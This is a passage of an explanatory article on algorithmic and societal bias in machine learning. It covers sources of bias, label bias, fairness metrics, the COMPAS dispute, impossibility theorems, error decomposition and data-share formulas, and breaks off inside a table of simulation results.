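# Algorithmic bias, societal bias and discrimination from unrepresentative AI training data

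## What algorithmic bias and societal bias are

Algorithmic bias is unequal error or treatment between groups of people that comes from a computer system's data or design. Societal bias is inequality or prejudice in the world, which a system can reproduce even when its data is an accurate sample and its design is sound. Both terms come up mostly in discussions of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software finds patterns in past records and uses them to make predictions about new cases. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use such predictions to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, extra care or release before trial.

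Algorithmic bias and societal bias can look the same from outside. Suppose a bank's software approves fewer women than men. The bank may have hardly any records of women to learn from, in which case the software is often wrong about them and more records should help. Or women in that country may earn less and repay less often, in which case the forecasts are accurate and more records will change nothing. The word "bias" doesn't help to tell these cases apart. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, call "biased" an overloaded word, and *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) reviews the divergent meanings that researchers give it.

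### How a model learns from records

A predictive model is a formula with adjustable numbers. It takes in features, which are facts about a person such as income, age or postcode, and outputs a prediction, such as whether the person will repay a loan. Developers set the adjustable numbers using training data, which consists of past cases. Each case includes the person's features and a label, which is the recorded outcome, such as "repaid", "hired" or "rearrested".

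Lattimore, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2020), in *Using artificial intelligence to make decisions*, a technical paper by the Australian Human Rights Commission and four partner organisations, work with logistic regression, a simple and common kind of model. It multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

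During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The company then picks a threshold, say 0.7, and accepts everyone who scores above it. Nobody knows yet whether a new applicant will repay. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) explains that the model has to estimate this unknown outcome from known pairs of features and labels, so its only information about repayment is what somebody recorded about earlier borrowers.

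A feature can have a large weight without causing the outcome. Lattimore and colleagues give the example of web searches for flu remedies, which predict flu well even though stopping the searches would not prevent any cases. For the same reason, a feature can serve as a proxy variable that stands in for another. Postcode can stand in for race, and browsing history for sex, so deleting the race or sex column often leaves much of that information in the data.

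Developers normally hold back part of their dataset as test data and report the model's accuracy on it. The people the system is used on are yet another population. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, distinguish the "development population" from the "use population" and list ways the two can differ. Data from smartphone apps misses many poorer and older people. Data from Boston may not represent people in Indianapolis, or even people in Boston if it is 30 years old. The general term for such a mismatch is distribution shift.

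Past decisions can also create the mismatch. A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant is rearrested before trial only if it releases the defendant. Mitchell and colleagues call this the problem of selective labels: the people whom earlier decision-makers turned down have no recorded outcome, and developers usually leave them out of the training data, even though the finished model will be used to assess people like them.

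A good test score offers limited protection against bias, because test data usually comes from the same collection as the training data. If the collection has few young people, the test data will too, and if a prejudiced clerk labelled it, the test labels will carry the same prejudice. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in their experiments by distorting only the data used to develop the model and leaving the test data unchanged. A developer whose only dataset is already faulty can't do this, because they have no clean copy to test against.

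### Three places where inequality can enter

Lattimore and colleagues classify the inequality in a system's results by its source. They call inequality that already exists in society, outside the system, societal bias (G1). They use the term algorithmic bias for inequality added by data that is inaccurate, insufficient, unrepresentative or out of date (G2), and for inequality added by the system's design or configuration (G3).

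The running example is a company that uses a model to pick profitable customers and finds that it picks mostly men. Under G1, men really are more profitable customers, for instance because of the gender pay gap, and the model's output accurately reflects this. Under G2, the records are misleading because they may be decades old or contain too few women. Under G3, the records are fine but the model is, for example, too simple to represent two groups whose outcomes depend on different things, so it learns a rule that fits the majority.

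The three amounts can add up, and G2 and G3 can amplify G1. A design choice can also offset some of the inequality in society. For example, a company might deliberately set a lower acceptance threshold for a disadvantaged group, which opens what the paper describes as a G3 gap pointing downwards. A gap between the data and the decisions may therefore be a policy rather than a fault.

The scheme is useful mainly because each source has its own remedy. Fresh or additional data reduces G2, while a more flexible model, or one with access to the features that distinguish the groups, reduces G3. Neither remedy reduces G1, which requires either deliberately adjusting the decisions or changing the society that produced the records. Mitchell and colleagues accept that societal bias may have no technical solution.

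The Commission's paper also gives a broader definition, under which algorithmic bias is any "erroneous or unjustified" difference in treatment between two groups. That definition could include an accurate model that reproduces an unjust pay gap, although the G1 label places such a model outside algorithmic bias. The narrower usage, which counts only G2 and G3 as algorithmic, is more helpful because the name of the problem then indicates what might fix it.

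Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum made a similar division in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which distinguished three kinds of bias. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes. Technical bias comes from technical constraints and design decisions. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or the surrounding society have changed since the system was designed. Lawyers still draw on these categories, for example in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). The categories only roughly match G1, G2 and G3. Pre-existing bias includes the prejudices of individual designers as well as inequality at large, and an out-of-date dataset, which the Commission puts under G2, is closest to emergent bias.

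Mitchell and colleagues distinguish statistical bias from societal bias. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is, caused by unrepresentative sampling or measurement error. Societal bias is whatever remains objectionable when the data is representative and accurate.

### When more data helps

Suresh and Guttag open with two invented examples that show why the source of a bias matters. An engineer building a smile detector notices that it misses smiles on women more often than on men. She collects many more pictures of women, until the data has equal numbers of both sexes, and the detector improves on women. A colleague is building a model to predict which job candidates are suitable, using a dataset of candidates rated by people. His model rates women as suitable much less often than men. He also collects data on many more women,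 but the model's results don't change.

The smile detector's problem was under-representation, because its training data had too few examples of women for it to learn what their smiles look like. The labels were correct, so each new picture added correct information. In the hiring data, the label was a human opinion of the candidate, used in place of the candidate's actual qualification. If raters mark women down, adding more women rated in the same way teaches the model to reproduce the raters' habits more precisely.

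The formal version separates three operations that turn the world into a dataset. A sampling function *s* selects which people are included. Functions *r* and *t* turn each person's true characteristics and true outcome into the recorded features and label. Collecting more data changes only *s*, so it helps when the fault lies there, but relying on it means assuming that *r* and *t* are acceptable. Purely random errors in the records average out as data accumulates, but errors that fall more heavily on one group remain however large the dataset grows.

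Altogether Suresh and Guttag name six sources of harm:

- historical bias, where the world itself is not as one would want a model to reproduce it
- representation bias, where the development data has too few examples of some part of the use population
- measurement bias, where the features or labels are poor stand-ins for the real quantity, and worse ones for some groups
- aggregation bias, where one model covers groups whose outcomes follow different patterns
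- evaluation bias, where the test data or the measure of success is a bad match for the people in use
- deployment bias, where people use the finished system for something other than its intended task

A later version of the list adds a seventh, learning bias, which arises in the model itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends those seven to nine. In the Commission's terms, historical bias is G1, representation and measurement bias are G2, and aggregation bias is mostly G3. Evaluation bias is a little different from the others, because a bad test fails to catch an unequal model rather than making the model unequal.

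The word "unrepresentative" is slightly misleading, because representation bias can occur even in a representative sample. If a group makes up 5% of the population, it will also make up 5% of a perfectly representative sample, and that may still be too few examples for the model to learn the group's patterns. Ordinary training gives every record the same weight, so a model can do well overall while doing badly on a small group. A group is therefore under-represented when the data contains fewer examples of it than the model needs, whatever its share of the population.

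### Label bias, the disputed border case

Label bias is a fault in the recorded outcome that falls more heavily, or in a different direction, on one group. Ceccon and colleagues make this exact for their experiments. They take the members of a disadvantaged group whose true label is positive ("repaid", "no reoffence") and flip a share *f* of those labels to negative:

f = Pr(recorded label is negative | true label is positive, person belongs to the disadvantaged group)

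When f = 0, the record is unchanged, and when f = 1, it lists every deserving member of the group as undeserving.

This is hard to place in a scheme that separates society from data, because a prejudice in society usually causes the false record in the data. Lattimore and colleagues count it as G2. In their hypothetical case, call-centre staff at an electricity company are less willing to give customers with south-east Asian names or accents extra time to pay. Those customers then run up more late fees, and the company's records show them as less profitable. The late fees are real, so calling the label false depends on assuming that these customers would have paid like everybody else if the staff had treated them equally.

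Suresh and Guttag classify the same kind of fault as measurement bias. Their main example is arrests, which are a different measure of crime in minority neighbourhoods than elsewhere if police patrol those neighbourhoods more heavily. Ceccon and colleagues list label bias as one of three data biases, alongside under-representation and proxies, but also write that labels "reflect undesirable disparities in society". Mitchell and colleagues explicitly say that the categories overlap, and they use arrests as an example too. In their view, a racist policing system makes arrest data statistically biased, but even a perfect measurement of crime, with no statistical bias, would carry societal bias, because society shapes both the crime rates and the definition of crime.

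*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), a paper on modelling bias with probabilistic logic programs, starts from a 2023 model that had separate parameters for poor measurement of a group's labels and for systemic bias in the group's past. The two were mathematically equivalent, so *ProbLog4Fairness* merges them into a single parameter when it generates data. This is a strong reason to doubt that anyone can identify the cause of a skewed label from the dataset alone, since different causes can produce identical records.

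Bias in hiring models can be classified in different ways. Suresh and Guttag classify the bias in their imaginary hiring model as measurement bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* classifies the bias in Amazon's real hiring tool, which became publicly known in 2018, as historical bias, because "the data was accurate" and the problem lay in the world it described. Both can be right, because the type of bias depends on what the label is supposed to measure. The label "hired" accurately records whom a company hired, but it may be a badly inaccurate measure of who would have done the job well.

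Mitchell and colleagues' thought experiment suggests a practical test, which is to ask whether the gap between the groups would disappear if somebody measured the intended quantity perfectly. The part that would disappear is label bias, and the rest is societal bias. Answering the question takes evidence from outside the dataset. For drug offences, Lattimore and colleagues mention that researchers can compare a community's arrests for possession with the amount of drugs in its sewage.

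### Two meanings of "historical bias"

The main sources use "historical bias" to mean nearly opposite things. Lattimore and colleagues use it to mean data that no longer reflects reality. Their example is a model trained on records from a time when women had fewer opportunities at work, and in their simulation, retraining on current data nearly eliminated the gap. Suresh and Guttag, and *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019), which follows them, use it to mean inequality in the world that would appear in the data even with perfect sampling and measurement. Retraining on current data doesn't remove this inequality, because current data reflects it too.

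Suresh and Guttag classify outdated data as representation bias, using the example of data from Boston 30 years ago. Recommending newer data to fix historical bias is therefore sound advice if the term has the Commission's meaning, but useless if it has Suresh and Guttag's.

### Selection rate, true positive rate and precision

Most measures of gaps between groups use three fractions. The selection rate is the share of a group that the system accepts. The true positive rate is the share of a group's suitable members that it accepts. Precision is the share of those accepted who are suitable. It also helps to know the base rate, which is the share of the whole group that is suitable. The counts in the table are invented, and each group has 100 applicants.

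| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly suitable | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Accepted | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Accepted and suitable | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 48% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Researchers say that a system meets selection parity (or demographic parity) if selection rates are equal across groups, equal opportunity if true positive rates are equal, and precision parity if precision is equal. Groups B and C both have selection rates 20 points below A's. B's whole shortfall follows from its lower base rate, since a suitable person in B has the same chance of selection as a suitable person in A. One would expect this pattern from societal bias. Group C has as many suitable people as A, but the system rejects more than half of them, which points to a fault in the data or the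 design. Precision is 80% in all three groups, so it does not show these differences.

The true positive rate separates the two biases only if the labels are correct. Suppose that 20 of the suitable people whom the system rejected in group C are recorded as unsuitable, which is label bias with f = 0.4. The records now list 30 suitable people in C, of whom the system accepted 24. The measured true positive rate rises to 80%, and C becomes indistinguishable from B. In a simulation by Lattimore and colleagues, label bias likewise produced a wide gap in selection rates but almost none in the true positive rate or precision.

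Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, makes a related criticism of standard audits, which compute one gap and compare it with a fixed threshold. The gap cannot show whether a difference is unjustified bias or is explained by legitimate, task-relevant features, and in small groups it may be mostly noise.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Discrimination is a legal concept and is not the same as either kind of bias. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of a protected attribute such as race, sex, age or disability. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule to everyone that disadvantages people who share such an attribute, without sufficient justification. The related doctrine in the United States is disparate impact. The ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, guidance from the UK's data protection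 regulator, gives the example of a model that uses working hours, and no protected attribute, to recommend redundancies. The model can discriminate against women if more women in that sector work part-time.

Biased output can still be lawful. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose system gives women lower credit scores, which may be lawful under equality law if the system is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Australian law exempts some insurance and superannuation decisions that rest on actuarial or statistical data. It also permits special measures that favour a group to remedy past disadvantage, so a scholarship scheme that selects 80% of suitable women and 60% of suitable men may be legal even though it fails equal opportunity. Bias can also be lawful because the statutes do not cover the people it disadvantages. Lattimore and colleagues point out that Australian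 law does not expressly prohibit discrimination by socio-economic status, though poorer people are often worst affected by algorithmic bias.

Equal selection rates don't prove equal treatment. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the two effects cancel and the rates match. The model still applies a different rule to members of the group than to everyone else.

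## What theory says about small groups and unequal base rates

Training usually means making the average error over all records as small as possible, and an average can hide a small group almost completely. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the overall error as the sum of each group's error multiplied by the group's share of the population:

overall error = (share of A × error in A) + (share of B × error in B) + …

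Suppose that 99% of people belong to a majority for whom a model is wrong 5% of the time, and 1% belong to a minority for whom it is wrong 30% of the time. The overall error is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 30% = 5.25%. A developer who looks only at that total will hardly notice that the minority's error rate is six times as high. Correcting the disparity would also do little to reduce the overall error that training minimizes. Removing every mistake about the minority would lower the total by 0.3 percentage points, almost exactly as much as cutting the majority's error from 5% to 4.7%.

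### One rule for two groups

The arithmetic is most harmful when the same fact predicts different outcomes in different groups. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications, 9,500 from older people and 500 from young people. Of the older applicants, 1,000 have no credit file, and 300 of those would repay. Of the young applicants, 400 have no file, and 320 of those would repay, since many of them have never borrowed.

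| Applicants with no credit file | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Young | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| All | 620 | 780 | 1,400 |

The bank accepts anyone who is more likely than not to repay. If its rule ignores age, it has to treat all 1,400 people alike. Only 620 of them (44%) would repay, so it refuses them all, including 320 creditworthy young people.

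Suppose the data has four times as many young applicants. Of the 2,600 people with no file, 1,580 (61%) would then repay, so the rule accepts everyone with no file, including 700 older people who will not repay. If the extra young people are only in the training data and the bank's actual applicants are the same as before, young applicants gain, but the bank's predictions get worse overall. Its mistakes about people with no file rise from 620 to 780.

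A rule that can use age, or a similar feature such as years since leaving school, accepts young people with no file and refuses older ones. It makes 380 mistakes on the original applicants, wrongly refusing 300 older people and wrongly accepting 80 young people. The bank may or may not be legally allowed to use age.

The bank already has plenty of data on young people, but the decision here depends on their share of all the records. If the bank collected ten times as many records of both groups, 6,200 out of 14,000 people with no file would repay, and the rule would still refuse them all. The bank could reverse the decision without new records by counting each young applicant four times, which has exactly the same effect as finding three more like each of them. Adding young applicants makes no difference until about 667 young people in the data have no file, and then the outcome changes at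 once for everyone with no file.

Suresh and Guttag would classify this as aggregation bias. They point out that ignoring group membership when making predictions does not solve it. Their medical example is HbA1c, a blood measurement that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. HbA1c levels differ in complex ways by ethnicity and sex, so a single model of diabetic complications may suit no group well, even if the training data has equal numbers from each.

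Separate rules, however, each have to be learned from fewer people. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) fitted a separate model to each group, and error rates rose for both groups because neither model could learn from the other group's records.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues offer a way to sort out these different causes of error. Imagine running the same training procedure on many random datasets of the same size. For any type of person, the resulting models will mostly agree on one prediction, which the paper calls the main prediction. There is also a best possible prediction, the one that would be right most often given the recorded features. A group's error then has three parts:

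- bias, the error that arises because the main prediction differs from the best possible one
- variance, the error that arises because a model trained on one particular dataset departs from the main prediction
- noise, the error that remains even with the best possible prediction

"Bias" has a purely statistical meaning here, so "model bias" is a safer name for it. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected gap in error between groups 0 and 1 splits in the same way:

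gap = |(noise₀ − noise₁) + (model bias₀ − model bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁)|

For yes/no predictions, the terms can be negative, as the credit example shows. The best prediction for young people with no file is "will repay", which would be wrong for 20% of them. The age-blind rule predicts the opposite for all of them, so its model bias for this group is 100%. But it is right about the 20% who would not repay, so the noise term is −20% and the total error is 80%. For older people with no file, the rule makes the best prediction, so their 30% error is all noise. Variance is close to zero in both groups because almost any large sample of these applicants would produce the same rule.

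The split is useful because each part responds to different remedies.

| Part of a group's error | More examples of the group | More informative features | A different type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model bias | No, though it may shift the bias to another group | Sometimes | Yes, if it is more flexible |
| Variance | Yes | No, and extra features can add to it | Yes, if it is simpler |
| Noise | No | Yes | No |

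A difference in variance often comes from a difference in sample size, and collecting more examples of the smaller group is most likely to help in this case. In an experiment with US census data, Chen and colleagues found that the gap between men and women in missed high earners fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. A difference in noise means the recorded features predict the outcome better in one group than in the other. Years of employment might predict repayment well for people with steady careers and poorly for people who took time off to raise children. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, but recording the reason for a career break might.

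Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between groups, nobody can equalise the groups' expected error without adding information or making some predictions worse than the best available. For example, the bank's age-aware rule is wrong about 30% of older people with no file and 20% of young people with no file. To equalise the two rates, the bank could turn away one in six of these young people at random. Its mistakes about them would rise from 80 to 120, bringing their error rate to 30%, without helping any older applicant. Chen and colleagues call such randomisation unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is, and argue that developers should first try to collect better data.

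In practice, it's hard to find out how large each part is. A developer can estimate variance by retraining on random subsets of the data. Model bias and noise both depend on the best possible prediction, which is normally unknown. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), a paper on how much predictions vary from one training run to another, therefore concludes that researchers often cannot estimate either one directly. When Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the noise in men's incomes, one method gave a range of 10% to 19% and another gave 0.1% to 4%. Comparing two models on the same data is easier, because the noise is the same for both and cancels out.

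A more serious limitation is that the calculation treats the labels as true. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave prejudice in the labels out of their analysis. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* mentions that people commonly call noise "label bias", but biased labels can have no noise at all. If a clerk recorded every young borrower as a defaulter, a model that knew applicants' ages could predict those records perfectly. Noise, model bias and variance would all be zero for young people, and the model would refuse every creditworthy one.

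### How error falls as a group's data grows

Rolf and colleagues propose a formula for how a group's error depends on the amount of training data:

error in group g ≈ σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups. σ_g determines how much the group's error depends on the number of its own examples, and τ_g determines how much it depends on the total number. The exponents p and q set how quickly the error falls as examples are added. If p = 1/2, quadrupling the group's examples halves the part of the error that depends on them, and if p = 1, it cuts that part to a quarter. The last term, δ_g, is the error that would remain however much data was added.

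At one extreme, a developer trains a separate model for each group, so other groups' records are irrelevant and τ_g = 0. At the other, group membership has no bearing on the prediction and the model correctly reflects this, so a record from any group is equally useful and σ_g = 0.

Most cases are in between. Rolf and colleagues work out one in which two groups share the same feature weights but have different starting levels. For example, an extra year of education might add the same amount to everyone's income, while one group starts from a lower base. Everyone's records help to estimate the effect of education, but only the group's own records help to estimate its starting level. With d features and random variation σ² in the outcome, the error in group g is:

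σ² × (1 + 1/n_g + a term that shrinks in proportion to d/n)

The formula fits the earlier split fairly well. The two terms that shrink are mostly variance. Chen and colleagues, who used a similar curve without the term for other groups' data, interpret the floor as noise plus the model bias that remains with unlimited data. More examples can reduce only the shrinking terms, but better features or a more suitable model can lower the floor.

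It also quantifies the problem of a representative sample that has too few members of a minority. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of both the population and a sample of 10,000 people, p = 1, and σ_g is equal in both groups. The part of the error that depends on a group's own examples is then proportional to 1/500 for the minority and 1/9,500 for the majority, so it is 19 times as large for the minority. A representative sample of 10 million would have 500,000 members of the minority, which would probably be plenty, but the bank's problem with credit files would remain because it depends on the group's share.

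One might think that a developer who cares only about overall accuracy should accept this, since the minority counts for so little in the total. Under the formula, that's wrong. The best share of the training data for each group is proportional to:

(population share × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

With p = 1 and equal σ_g, this is the square root of the population share, so the 5% minority should supply about 19% of the training data. Increasing the minority examples from 500 to roughly 1,870, while keeping the total at 10,000, cuts the minority's own-data error by 73% and raises the majority's by 17%. Across the whole population, this part of the error falls by 28%. It falls even though the minority has little weight in the average, because an extra example reduces error much more in a group with 500 examples than in one with 9,500.

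Rolf and colleagues prove that over-representing a small group is best when σ_g is equal across groups. With only two groups, they prove this is also true when σ_g is larger for the smaller group. A minority group may need no extra examples if its patterns are much easier to learn, and if σ_g is zero for every group, any mix works equally well. The proof also assumes that p and q are the same for every group, which was not always true in the paper's own datasets.

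I would be cautious about using the formula to plan data collection, and so are its inventors.

Many different values of σ_g, τ_g and the exponents can fit the same results, and Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into any one estimate. When they used ten small pilot samples of book reviews to calculate the best mix for a dataset eight times as large, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, also found such curves too unstable and used straight lines instead. The formula also assumes that other groups' data never does harm, but Rolf and colleagues observed such harm in a collection of skin images.

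Alloula and colleagues try to explain why some groups don't benefit when the training data includes more examples from them. They study fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a model that has already had general training and trains it further on a smaller dataset. The model turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and makes its prediction from those numbers. The researchers hypothesize that a group's share of the fine-tuning data matters only if the model's representations separate the groups.

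Alloula and colleagues prove one direction of this for a simple case, in which the representation is fixed and fine-tuning changes only the final step. If the representations of the two groups are distributed almost identically among people with the same true outcome, changing the mix of groups in the data can hardly change one group's accuracy without changing the other's. In the scaling formula, σ_g is then close to zero. They do not prove the reverse, that well-separated groups always need their own data, and rely on experiments for that claim.

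### Unequal base rates with perfect data

None of these remedies addresses societal bias. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another would repay a loan, and that a bank has a model that is never wrong. Baumann treats such a perfect predictor as an ideal that is impossible in practice. The bank would accept 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, a 20-point gap in selection rates. The true positive rate and precision would be 100% in both groups. Noise, model bias and variance would all be zero, so more data could not improve the model.

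The bank could still close the gap by accepting 50% of each group. For every 100 applicants from each group, it would have to refuse 10 in the first who would repay and accept 10 in the second who would not. That may be a reasonable policy, particularly if past discrimination caused the difference in repayment, but the bank would be choosing to depart from accurate predictions.

### The COMPAS dispute

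Unequal base rates cause a further problem when predictions are imperfect, as real ones are. This problem became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score sold by Northpointe that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. According to the summary of its findings in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Among defendants who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk score.

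Northpointe replied that precision was equal, since defendants with high-risk scores reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Another group of critics, Flores and colleagues, showed that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same rate of reoffending regardless of the defendant's race. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, confirmed the figures from both sides, which were using different definitions of fairness.

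She then showed that the definitions conflict. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system wrongly flags, in this case defendants who did not reoffend but had a high-risk score. If p is the base rate, then:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

If two groups have different base rates but equal precision and equal true positive rates, their false positive rates must differ. This follows from the definitions of these measures and holds for any yes/no prediction, except in trivial or unrealistic cases, such as a system that never flags anyone wrongly.

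In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose, for illustration, that precision and the true positive rate were both 60% in each group. The false positive rate would be 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. If a high-risk score added a year to a sentence, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average almost two months more than white defendants who would not have reoffended. (The invented groups A and B in the earlier table of selection rates show the same thing. Their precision and true positive rates are all 80%, but the false positive rates are 20% and 9%.)

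Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 70%, 70% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score
- balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups
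- balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The proof is short. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. In a group with base rate p:

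(1 − p)x + py = p

With p = 60%, this gives x = 1.5 × (1 − y), and with p = 40%, it gives x = 0.67 × (1 − y). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, and the only values that satisfy both equations are x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone with the outcome then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that if all three conditions almost hold, then either the base rates are almost equal or the predictions are almost perfect. The result applies to human judges as well as software, and to any data, however it was collected. Giving up calibration makes it possible to satisfy both balance conditions, but then the same score corresponds to different probabilities in different groups, and a judge who knows this has a reason to treat the groups differently.

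Nobody seriously disputes these mathematical results, but their implications for COMPAS are less clear. They show that some gap in error rates was unavoidable given equal precision and unequal base rates, but not that the gap had to be as large as it was, or that it was harmless. Chouldechova found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After adjusting for age, sex, number of previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. She also pointed out that equal precision is optional. Equalising false positive rates while keeping precision equal would mean missing about 70% of black defendants who reoffend, but letting precision differ a little would allow much more balanced error rates.

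### Whether an observed gap is real

The base rates of 51% and 39% measure recorded reoffending, which the analysis above treats as actual reoffending. Many crimes never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, and warns that her findings could be misleading if offenders in one group are more likely to be caught.

Suppose that 60% of each group reoffends, and the police catch 85% of the black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones. The recorded base rates will be 51% and 39%, the same as in Broward County. They would also be 51% and 39% if those were the true rates and the police caught every reoffender. The first case is label bias and the second is societal bias, and no one could tell them apart from the recorded rates alone.

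Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) turn this into a general argument in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They distinguish the construct space (the qualities a decision-maker cares about), the observed space (what has been measured) and the decision space (the outcomes). For example, a university may care about an applicant's perseverance but have only a questionnaire score. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so connecting it to the data requires an assumption, and the paper describes two common ones.

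Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements are close to the truth, so a gap in the data is a real gap. Under "we're all equal", the groups are essentially the same in the qualities that matter, so a gap in the data comes from how people were measured. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses simpler and stricter versions of both assumptions, and likewise concludes that one of them has to be assumed because the true outcome typically can't be measured.

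The assumption determines which remedy is appropriate. If the records are accurate, treating people with similar records similarly is fair, and forcing equal outcomes is unfair to some individuals. If the groups are really equal, forcing equal outcomes corrects for errors in the records, and relying on the records discriminates. In the lending example, if the recorded repayment rates of 60% and 40% are accurate, accepting 50% of each group produces 20 wrong decisions per 200 applicants. Following the records also produces 20 wrong decisions if both groups would really repay at 60% and the records wrongly list 20 people per 100 in the second group as defaulters. All 20 are refusals of creditworthy people in the second group.

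One reply to this argument is that the two assumptions aren't the only options. Friedler and colleagues themselves accept that faulty measurement can exaggerate real differences. I think this makes the problem harder, since the true gap in reoffending could then be anywhere between zero and the recorded 12 points, or even outside that range.

 Assuming some intermediate figure would be no better supported by the records than assuming either extreme.

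A better reply is that analysts can also use evidence from outside the records. Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that verbal questions in the SAT, an American university admissions test, worked differently for African-American students, which is evidence about the measurement itself. The comparison of drug arrests with drugs in sewage also provides outside evidence. If such evidence established that the police catch 85% of reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other, an analyst could correct the recorded rates without assuming that the groups are equal. Friedler and colleagues allow for this when they write that the true similarity between people is unknowable unless the measurements are accurate or someone supplies the relationship between measurement and truth. Their argument therefore shows only that the dataset can't settle the question by itself. Outside evidence also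 requires assumptions. For example, sewage can indicate how much of a drug a neighbourhood uses, but not how many people use it.

An institution can also adopt "we're all equal" as a policy instead of a factual claim. A university might accept that applicants from poor schools are less well prepared and still decide not to hold this against them, because they didn't choose their schools. Friedler and colleagues treat the two versions as mathematically equivalent, which is correct for choosing a decision rule. But the difference matters for diagnosing the bias, because the university accepts that the gap is real and is responding to societal bias rather than to a faulty measurement.

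*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) reviews economic theories that further complicate the idea of a "real" gap. Statistical discrimination means treating people differently because their group predicts something relevant, without any hostility towards the group. In some of these theories, the groups already differ when they reach an employer, for example because of past discrimination or differences in income. In others, the groups start out identical and the employer's beliefs create the difference. If an employer expects few women to be qualified and sets them a higher bar, training is less worthwhile for women, so fewer of them train and the employer's belief comes true.

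An accurate test of skill would then show a real gap between men and women who started with equal ability. "We're all equal" would be true before they decided whether to train, and "what you see is what you get" would be true by the time they applied for the job. Changing the employer's hiring rule might close this gap where better measurement would not, because the base rate depends on how the employer treats applicants.

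## Simulations and experiments that change the training data

Researchers who create or alter a dataset know where a gap between groups comes from, which the dataset alone can't show. They can vary one thing, such as the share of women in the records, keep everything else the same and measure how the model's errors change. In a simulation, they also choose each person's true outcome, which real records never fully capture.

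### A simulated electricity company

Lattimore and colleagues simulated an electricity company that uses a model to predict which applicants will be profitable, and offers those applicants a cheap contract. They invented the customers partly to protect privacy and partly because real records often contain several biases at once. They built one main problem into each of their five scenarios. The model is always a logistic regression, normally trained on 10,000 records, and the results were the same with 20,000 and 50,000. Profitability also depends on random factors missing from the model's data, such as whether someone tends to pay bills on time, so the model cannot predict it perfectly.

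The table compares the affected group with everyone else, before and after a remedy. For example, −25% under "selection rate" means that the company selects members of the group 25% less often than everyone else.

| Built-in problem (group affected) | Remedy | Selection rate | True positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower incomes (Indigenous applicants) | Lower threshold | −25% → −2% | −4% → +5% | −8% → −23% |
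| Outdated records (women) | Current data | −16% → −1% | −13% → 0 | +5% → +1% |
| Label bias (south-east Asian applicants) | Correct labels | −10% → −1% | −1% → 0 | −1% → +1% |
| Under-representation (under-25s) | 900 more records | +23% → not reported | −9% → not reported | +2% → not reported |
| Age missing from the data (under-25s) | Include age | −18% → +5% | −9% → +6% | +18% → +7% |

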